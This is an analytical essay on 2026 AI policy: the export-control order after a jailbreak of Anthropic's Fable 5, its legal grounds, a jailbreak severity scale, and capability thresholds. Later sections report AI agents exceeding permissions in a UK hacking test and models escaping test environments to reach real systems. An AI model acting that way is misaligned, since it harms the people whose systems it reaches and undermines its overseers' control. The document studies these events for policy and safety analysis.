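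| Could other models do the same? | An official said no other model on the market surpassed the level Mythos had set | Weaker models reproduced the results in Amazon's report |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | A source close to the company said it did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| Had the government accepted the launch? | Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway | The government had explicitly approved the release |
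| Was there Chinese access? | An unnamed source said officials suspected a China-linked group | The White House never raised this with the company |

Anthropic's best evidence is its comparison with weaker models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If these results hold up, the reported examples show nothing an attacker could not already have got from other models.

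But the comparison covers only the examples in the report. Amazon's researchers apparently had just a few days with the public version of Fable 5, and someone with more time might have taken the technique further. A small gap in the safeguards on a very capable model could be more worrying than the same gap in a weaker one, even if the first results look identical. Anthropic says the technique allowed only routine defensive work that its classifiers blocked as a precaution. To check that, outsiders would need to see Amazon's report and independent attempts to extend the technique, and neither is public.

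Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, also did not mention the exploit code, which appears only in the 30 June account. The statement said the company had reviewed a demonstration that identified a few minor, previously known flaws. Anthropic may not have known all the details that evening, since it complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence, but it had already reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

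One outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report during the dispute and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the researchers had found. Her view is informed but not neutral, since Anthropic chose to show her the report and she also signed the open letter. Testers at CAISI, the government's own AI testing unit, would be better placed to judge. According to Anthropic, they examined the original and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has reported their view accurately, it is hard to reconcile with an emergency order based on the original safeguards.

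Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, has said more on the record than any other official. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department had evaluated the risk of spreading the model and that CAISI was responsible for such assessments. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. No evaluation has been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI examined the bypass before or after Lutnick signed the letter.

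The timing partly supports Sacks on the alleged refusal. Anthropic did not take the models down within the 90 minutes its own source described, and it kept them online until the letter compelled it to act. It is much less clear whether the company also refused to fix the problem. The eventual fix required a newly trained classifier that wasn't ready until the end of June, so a demand to fix or withdraw the model that afternoon was in practice a demand to withdraw it. Records of the calls could show what each side offered.

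The claim about China is the weakest of the administration's reasons, at least on public evidence. The Semafor story *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) attributed it to one unnamed person. Semafor said it was unclear how the government came to suspect this or what evidence it had.

It is also unclear from the record whether officials wanted to punish Anthropic. They had clashed with the company before, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon's earlier measures in August. But that case concerned a different department and a dispute about military contracts, and a White House official called the two fights completely unrelated. The National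 Security Agency's earlier push for controls suggests that some officials had their own security worries. Both hostility towards Anthropic and fear of its model may have contributed to the order.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. These letters take effect without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

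Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

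Suppose an engineer in Toronto types a question to Fable 5, and Anthropic's servers in the United States send back an answer. The order is lawful only if something in that exchange counts as an export, which could be the model's parameters, the answer, or access to the model.

Rozenshtein argues that the parameters fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. An export control on them would mainly affect foreign employees who work with the parameters directly, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards.

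The model's answer does cross the border, and Rozenshtein suggests that it could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop something the rules already cover, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that Lutnick's letter covered the models, not particular answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone develop.

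The government's position is weakest on access. BIS advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside export controls if the provider did not transfer the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote use, and Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

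The department will probably point to distillation, in which a developer asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If foreign laboratories can extract a model's abilities this way, giving them access to it looks like a slow transfer of the technology. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's readable source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code. If access to a running program is not a controlled release just because someone could laboriously reconstruct its source code, it is hard to see why access to a model should be one because someone could distill it.

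The order's breadth and the procedure behind it also raise doubts. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government some factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence could use them. But the regulation deals with specific countries, while the order covered every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. The House members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 law. Kessler later said no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter did not need one.

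Rozenshtein called the legal theory plausible on 15 June, but he had to infer the grounds because the letter was not yet public. Assessments written after Bloomberg published the text were less favourable. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground" and raised a possible free speech objection, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit might have tested these arguments, but Lutnick lifted the controls a week after the company filed it.

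### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were under export controls, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. On 24 June, OpenAI's Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

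OpenAI complied on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the company described the arrangement as voluntary, but that Altman told employees it was not the company's preferred long-term approach. CAISI then tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July. The White House objected to reports that it had approved the launch. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), an official said that "no such permission is required or granted".

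The request to OpenAI weakens the charge that officials cared only about Anthropic, because they also held back a favoured rival once it had a comparable model. But OpenAI negotiated before its launch and kept working with testers throughout, while Anthropic received a legal order three days after its launch. OpenAI had been discussing its release with the administration since before that order, and Anthropic says it had also held discussions with the administration before launching Fable 5.

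### The terms of return

The main technical change was a new classifier that Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to the less capable Opus 4.8.

That figure applies to only one jailbreak technique, and it is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic replies that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and it relies on other defences, including monitoring, to catch misuse.

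The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and the safety margin was already wider than for any earlier Anthropic model. The company has not published how large the increase is.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give designated officials early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models, so that they can test both before a broad release.
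- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up dedicated teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with officials and other developers towards a shared voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic says the four promises combine existing work with new proposals, so not all of them were concessions. It also began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentions a commitment to work on protocols and standards for releases but does not explain it. No public document makes the promises legally enforceable.

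According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible at present. By the end of June, they had settled for a fix for one known bypass technique and a promise of closer cooperation.

### What urgency can excuse

Officials had a reasonable argument for acting first and explaining later. On 12 June they believed they had proof that a widely available model would give hacking help its safeguards should have blocked, and some may have suspected that a hostile group was already using it. A conventional rule would have taken months. Taking a closed model offline is also reversible, unlike a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. A cautious official could defend a few days of disruption, even on incomplete evidence, if the alternative was a serious chance of such an attack.

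This argument helps most with the first of the five tests, whether a standard existed before the case. None did. The export laws were in force, but no rule defined what kind of bypass would justify withdrawing a model, and the voluntary testing framework under the executive order was weeks from completion. Officials complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order, although the order did not require developers to submit models. Anthropic had at least notified the government of the launch and let it test the safeguards. A government facing a real emergency deserves some latitude on this test.

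Urgency is a weaker excuse for not giving reasons. Lutnick had little time to write a full explanation on 12 June, but the controls lasted 18 days, and he could have given a judge or a congressional committee a classified account in that time. He could also have given Anthropic written evidence so its engineers knew what to fix. An emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act, which includes a right to a quick hearing, would still have let the government act the same evening.

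The order applied to only one company, which is a problem under the third test unless no comparable model existed. The administration's position was roughly that none did, and its later request to OpenAI is consistent with a threshold at the level of Mythos. But the stated reason for the order was a bypass of safeguards, and Anthropic's comparison suggests that models that stayed online could do everything in Amazon's report. Officials never published a test that would distinguish Fable 5 from those models.

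It is harder to judge whether the order lowered the risk of hacking, since nobody knows what attackers would have done with Fable 5 during those 18 days, but it did lead to a repair of the known bypass. Including Mythos 5 is more difficult to justify as a way to reduce that risk. Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, and the vetted users of Mythos 5 already had a version with fewer safeguards. Cutting those users off did nothing about the bypass and stopped them from using the model to find and repair flaws. The decision makes more sense as a response to the earlier dispute about which organisations Anthropic had given access. If that was the reason, officials had known about the problem for weeks, and the case for acting within hours is much weaker.

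On the fifth test, Anthropic could apply for licences or try to persuade Lutnick, but the letter provided for no hearing and set no deadline for a decision. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "least answerable instrument" the administration had. Lutnick began and ended the order by private letter. When a congressman asked in July whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

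## Whether limits on one capability make people safer

The June export controls and the testing process under Executive Order 14409 are both capability-specific measures, which apply to a model because of one thing it can do, in this case hacking. Such a limit can reduce the harm attackers do with the model. It can also take the model away from people who would have used it to repair software, and attackers may switch to another model.

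### Four quantities

A limit on one capability does more good than harm if the harm it prevents, H × (1 − s) × T, is greater than the loss to defenders, D × T. Here H is the harm the capability would add each month without the limit, s is the share of that capability attackers can get elsewhere, T is the number of months the limit lasts, and D is what defenders lose each month.

In this invented example, the ability would add 100 units of harm a month, the limit lasts 0.6 months, and defenders lose 40 units a month.

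| Share attackers can get elsewhere | Harm prevented | Cost to defenders | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 | 40 × 0.6 = 24 | Loss of 6 |
| 20% | 100 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 | 40 × 0.6 = 24 | Gain of 24 |

With these numbers, the limit does as much good as harm if attackers can get 60% of the ability elsewhere. Only the duration of 0.6 months comes from a real case, the controls on Fable 5, which lasted 18 days.

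If the share stays the same, a longer limit makes the gain or loss bigger but can't turn one into the other. In practice, the share rises as other developers catch up. Suppose it rises steadily from 20% to 100% over six months. It passes 60% after three months, when the limit has produced a net gain of 60 units. After that the limit produces a net loss, which cancels the whole gain by the end of the sixth month. An official who trusted those numbers would want the limit to expire after three months.

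The arithmetic counts a 1% monthly chance of an attack that does 10,000 units of damage as 100 units a month, but a government might reasonably accept losses of more than that to avoid it. The arithmetic may also count some harm as prevented when it is only postponed, if attackers wait for the limit to end and nobody has repaired anything in the meantime.

Defenders can also look for alternatives. The security professionals who opposed the June order argued that attackers could get the same abilities elsewhere and that defenders had lost their best tools. Both claims can be true if the alternatives suit attackers better. Stolen accounts, for example, are an option for criminals but not for banks. But if attackers have plenty of alternatives, defenders will usually have some too, which reduces the harm the limit does to them.

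### How much harm hacking ability adds

Nobody has measured H. The nearest thing is the simulated attacks run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In one, "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to a small, weakly defended company network and must complete a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the spring, Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished 2, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No model before Mythos had finished any.

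Those figures, often cited in arguments about the June order, are out of date. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished 3. CAISI (2026), in a joint assessment with AISI, reported that four publicly released closed models had completed the attack by August, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 runs. With only ten runs, the original difference of one run is almost no evidence of which model was better, and even the difference between 6 and 3 could be luck.

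AISI has since built a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168, over 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra cost $429 and took 42.6 hours.

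These tests show what a model can do for an attacker who has got past its safeguards, against a network that nobody is actively defending. AISI had disabled the safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the models worked without human help, and AISI did not measure how much further a skilled attacker could get by using a model.

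The evidence from real attacks is less dramatic. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that AI was helping software makers find far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Both can be true because attackers can use AI more without exploiting the newly found flaws.

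The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses behind these attacks were new. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally built for authorised security testing, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to other companies' models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tools worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and cost little to run. They were also noisy and easy to detect. The agency thought ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

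So at least part of this autumn's harm came from models that no limit on Anthropic or OpenAI could have kept from attackers. A model like Mythos could still add a lot to that harm. Presumably, few criminals have had one without its safeguards, and such models may be missing from the NCSC's account partly because the restrictions worked.

### What attackers can get elsewhere

Within days of the June shutdown, the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai released Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, models that anyone could download. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, called them "comparable" in Transformer but accepted that they had not been shown to equal Mythos.

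AISI's measurements suggest "comparable" was too strong. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks. On the longer simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. These results put it level with Anthropic's models from November 2025 and February 2026, before the jump Mythos Preview made in April. Still, the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen for most of 2025.

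Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, came out in July, and the company planned to publish its parameters by the end of the month. CAISI and AISI found that it completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

Kimi K3 did much worse at building exploits. On a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, it never got V8 to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. The best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

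The share of a capability that attackers can get elsewhere therefore depends heavily on the task. It was close to 100% for the flaws in Amazon's report on Fable 5, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. But no open-weight model that CAISI and AISI had tested by August came close to the best closed models at taking over a modern browser. So unless someone could have extended the bypass to exploits of that kind, the June order withheld little that attackers didn't already have.

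Attackers don't always want the best model, either. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run of a simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. A weaker model at a seventieth of the price may well suit a criminal who wants to try attacking thousands of badly protected companies, which is roughly the pattern the NCSC described in November.

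### Time bought and flaws patched

If open-weight models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, one would match the Mythos Preview of April 2026 between August and November. AISI warns that its past measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump, and Kimi K3's failure to build full exploits suggests they had not by August. But Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, which gives a similar date, so it would be rash to expect a restriction on one model to keep its capabilities out of open models for much more than half a year.

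Those months are useful only if somebody repairs software during them. By late May, Anthropic and its Glasswing partners had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them (about 6%). At the pace of the seven weeks since the Mythos announcement, patching the rest would have taken around two years. Mozilla did far better, fixing 271 bugs in a single Firefox release, according to Transformer. It employs engineers to check reports and write fixes, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

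Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that by the autumn major technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in one update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in October. But a patch protects only those who install it, and attackers can sometimes study it to find the flaw it repairs. Releasing patches faster can therefore increase the danger for organisations that are slow to install them.

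The backlog weakens one of the complaints about the June order. Maintainers already had about 1,500 known flaws to deal with, so they can't have run out of flaws to fix during the 18 days without a better tool for finding them. But they also lost help with checking reports and writing repairs, which probably mattered more.

The backlog also weakens the case for holding a model back, because a head start does little for a project that has nobody to act on it. More money for maintainers would make any future restriction more valuable. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. If he is right, D is fairly low for now and restrictions are easier to justify.

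By this standard, Project Glasswing is the best of the measures taken so far. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, attackers had few substitutes, and some of the most important defenders kept access. The main harm was to defenders who were not on Anthropic's list. By the time of the June order, attackers had better substitutes, and for its first two weeks the order also cut off the defenders Anthropic had selected.

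### Grading a jailbreak

When officials and Anthropic argued in June about how serious Amazon's bypass was, they had no agreed scale to use. Anthropic published a draft of one after restoring Fable 5, calling it Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Assessors would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
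- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The total determines the level, which is CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may not lower the result, but they may raise it if they think the scores understate the danger, for instance because a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and record CJS-0.

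Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain and the level on the scale would both have been substantial. If a jailbreak led a model to do the same today, the gain would be zero because every scanner detects the flaw, and the result would be CJS-0 even if the technique were public and easy to use.

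The scale sensibly accounts for how much of a capability is available elsewhere. Anthropic applies the same idea to Fable 5's safeguards, which are meant to block the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. But the scale doesn't count what defenders lose when a developer or government responds to a jailbreak, so a high score isn't enough to decide whether to withdraw a model.

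Companies wrote the scale, and they have an interest in low scores. The rule that stops the scoring at zero matches the defence Anthropic used in June. If weaker models could do everything the bypass made possible, Amazon's finding would score CJS-0. The rule may still be right, but the companies' interest in the result is a good reason for someone else to do the scoring, and the draft doesn't name an independent assessor.

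The baseline also changes as developers release new models. If several of them release capable models with weak safeguards, attackers' existing tools improve, so a jailbreak of any one model adds less and scores lower. Each developer could truthfully report that jailbreaks of its model add little, even as the danger from all the models together grows. Governments could guard against this by also tracking what attackers can do with all the tools available to them, as AISI partly does when it tests open-weight models.

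### How a legal trigger drifts

Nobody can directly measure how dangerous a model is before its release, so legislators base laws on a trigger, something measurable that tends to accompany danger. The trigger becomes less reliable when that connection weakens and the law stays the same. Britain's ban on certain types of dog used a poor trigger from the start, because many other dogs bite. A threshold for computing power was a fairly good trigger in 2023, when developers improved their models mainly by making the first stage of training larger.

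In January 2025, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers around the world were relying on that pattern just as companies were turning to other methods, such as having a model reason for longer before it answers. The computing power a model uses to answer questions doesn't count towards a training threshold. California still adopted its threshold of 10^26 operations that September.

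Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below California's threshold, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, added that because the rules relied on that threshold alone, they had not covered the break-in at Hugging Face, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

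Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations. McCandlish expects this to affect his own company more than most because he thinks it trains models more efficiently than its rivals. David Sacks objects that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers and help the richest laboratories. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), the proposed threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models. Anthropic's figures suggest that 10^27 is too high for most of its own models. Sacks's concern about cost is still reasonable, but a law can address much of it by exempting low-revenue companies, as SB 53 already does for its heavier duties.

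A lower threshold would also become outdated as methods improve. At the rates of progress that Barnett cited, a tenfold reduction would offset between seven months and two years of improvement.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would agree on limits and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of the reinforcement learning that follows, in which developers teach a model to write code and solve problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its model much better at hacking.

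As time passes, the computing threshold misses dangerous models. Testing the ability itself avoids this problem, but a fixed threshold for ability covers more and more ordinary models. Suppose the National Security Agency had set its secret threshold at the level of Mythos Preview in April. By August several closed models had probably reached it, and before long nearly every new frontier model would count as "covered", including models that offered attackers nothing beyond what they could already download. Officials can update their benchmark, but outsiders can't check whether they have.

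A model can also change after testing. Mythos Preview went from 3 to 6 completed runs because Anthropic supplied a newer version under the same name. Results also depend on how much text the model may process. AISI usually caps this amount in its short tasks so that it can compare models over time. Without the cap, the latest models succeed too often for the comparison to work. A threshold therefore needs to specify the model version and the text limit, and officials need to repeat the test when either changes.

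### The case for narrow measures

A trigger that changes over time may still be better than none, and officials can test for hacking ability, which they can't do for most of the dangers in the warnings. The test has a yes-or-no result, which is whether the model gets control of a simulated network. CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 seven days after its release, using a simulation they had already run on other models. Officials can also use such results to decide when to lift a restriction, because they show how much hacking ability attackers can already get elsewhere. No comparable test exists for whether a model would escape human control.

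Narrow measures also win agreement from people who share few other views. One administration signed an order on hacking even though its allies had dismissed safety proposals as something "doomers" wanted. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". A minister can want a power company's software repaired without having a view on whether AI could cause extinction. Meanwhile, broader bills have waited in Congress, and the wider standards they propose can't protect anyone until they become law.

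The extra time these measures provide is useful, despite the poor patching figures. Attackers can no longer use the 271 bugs fixed in Firefox against people whose browsers are up to date. A single flaw can affect millions of machines, so the percentage of flaws patched may understate the benefit if maintainers repair the worst ones first.

The most persuasive argument for limiting one capability is that doing so could prepare governments to deal with other dangers. To test a model for hacking, they need technical staff, secure computers, access to unreleased systems and engineers at the companies who will answer their questions. They could use all of these to test for other dangers. The Food and Drug Administration developed in a similar way. When Congress gave it the job in 1962 of checking that drugs were effective, it already had reviewers and a procedure from its safety work under the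 1938 law.

That history is encouraging, but it took 24 years and a second disaster. Politicians who have dealt with hacking may also feel they have dealt with AI, having used a rare period of attention on the part of the problem that was easiest to measure. The argument from learning is strongest if a narrow measure comes with a date for deciding whether to extend it, and Executive Order 14409 sets no such date for its testing process.

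### What a limit on hacking leaves out

In AISI's comparison, open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models at cyberattacks. AISI cautions that the comparison covers only cyberattacks, so it provides little evidence of how far behind open models are in other areas, such as the biological knowledge needed to make a weapon.

The more serious omission is a model that acts against its instructions. All four quantities assume a person who wants to do harm and needs a model to do it. If the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, the model is no less dangerous because attackers could get the same ability elsewhere, since every additional system that behaves badly adds to the harm. Restricting customers doesn't help much either, because the developer's staff and vetted partners still use the model, often with fewer safeguards.

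Classifiers that guard against misuse, like the ones on Fable 5, check whether a conversation involves forbidden work. But an agent can exceed its permissions during a task that its user was entitled to request, using methods that would be acceptable on a different computer. The CJS scale would not register such a case, because it involves no jailbreak.

Tests of ability can reveal this kind of behaviour, but usually by accident. In July, agents in one of AISI's hacking tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off some safety filters, so the rate in ordinary use could be very different. A score for hacking ability would not have separated those 10 runs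 from the other 112. AISI's security team noticed the problem from unusual data transfers out of its systems.

A trigger for this danger would have to be based on a count of the actions agents take without permission, over many runs and in conditions close to ordinary use. This is harder than checking whether a model has obtained an administrator's password, because somebody has to decide what the agent had permission to do. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. The measurement is still possible, and AISI's count, though crude, is closer to what the warnings about loss of control describe than any benchmark of hacking skill.

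## How renewed extinction warnings led to a voluntary accord

AISI's test was one of several that had effects outside the test environment in the summer of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their own models had got out of test environments and reached other people's systems. By then, employees and leaders of these companies were asking governments for a way to slow AI development.

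### Asking for brakes

On 4 June, two days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic published a blog post warning that recursive self-improvement might be close and could make people more likely to lose control of AI systems. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the company's main request, an option "to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that alignment research and public institutions could catch up.

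Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described Anthropic's blog post as urging a global pause. But a company can ask for the option of a pause while continuing at full speed, and Anthropic released Fable 5 five days later. The release is consistent with the post, which concerned slowing down together, but it shows that Anthropic did not intend to slow down alone.

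The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) treated the post as a repeat of the 2023 pause letter. It argued that AI had improved and spread for three years without wiping out humanity. It added that most "doomers" had retreated to predicting mass unemployment, while the American unemployment rate was only 4.3%. Three years without a catastrophe count against anyone who forecast one by 2026, but they are weaker evidence against Anthropic's new argument, which rests on an ability that AI systems didn't have in 2023.

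In late July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories a day after it appeared. They wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked for technical and governance tools to control the pace of automated AI research, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, reported that they called on the US government to help build them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the signatories wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, not to stop now, and that they disagreed about much else.

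Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Because the companies backed the letter, it is weaker evidence of what employees think when their employer disagrees, but better evidence that the companies would accept some form of coordination.

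On 4 September, in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all the frontier laboratories to agree among themselves on a pacing framework immediately. The companies, however, were asking government to help them coordinate. They had a legal reason to want officials involved, because competitors who agree among themselves to delay products can break antitrust law.

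### Breaches and a resignation

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems without permission. The best-known victim of OpenAI's models was Hugging Face. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, and Meta disclosed an incident in early August. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from an evaluation and then accessed someone else's systems (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Nextgov also reported in September that OpenAI agents had tried to hack an Education Department website.

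These incidents resemble the loss of control described in the warnings more closely than anything Mythos had done by April. The models could get past restrictions, and faulty test arrangements gave them the opportunity. It is harder to say whether they had a harmful propensity. A model that attacks a real target when told to hack a practice one may have misunderstood the boundary or treated it as another obstacle. People regained control in each case, and no source reports lasting damage.

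On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

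Coxon mainly contributed testimony about the companies' priorities and what his colleagues believed. He gave up a job to provide it, which partly answers the usual suspicion that such warnings are marketing. Hubinger's reply may be more important evidence, because he still worked for Anthropic and was conceding a weakness in his own field. The next day Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

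### What moved the White House

Trump responded on 29 September by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies. Judged by its content, the accord was a response to the summer's incidents. It promises that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which closely matches what had gone wrong. It does not mention pacing, which Anthropic, the July signatories, the state lawmakers and Coxon had all raised in some form. The same day, Trump said the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails".

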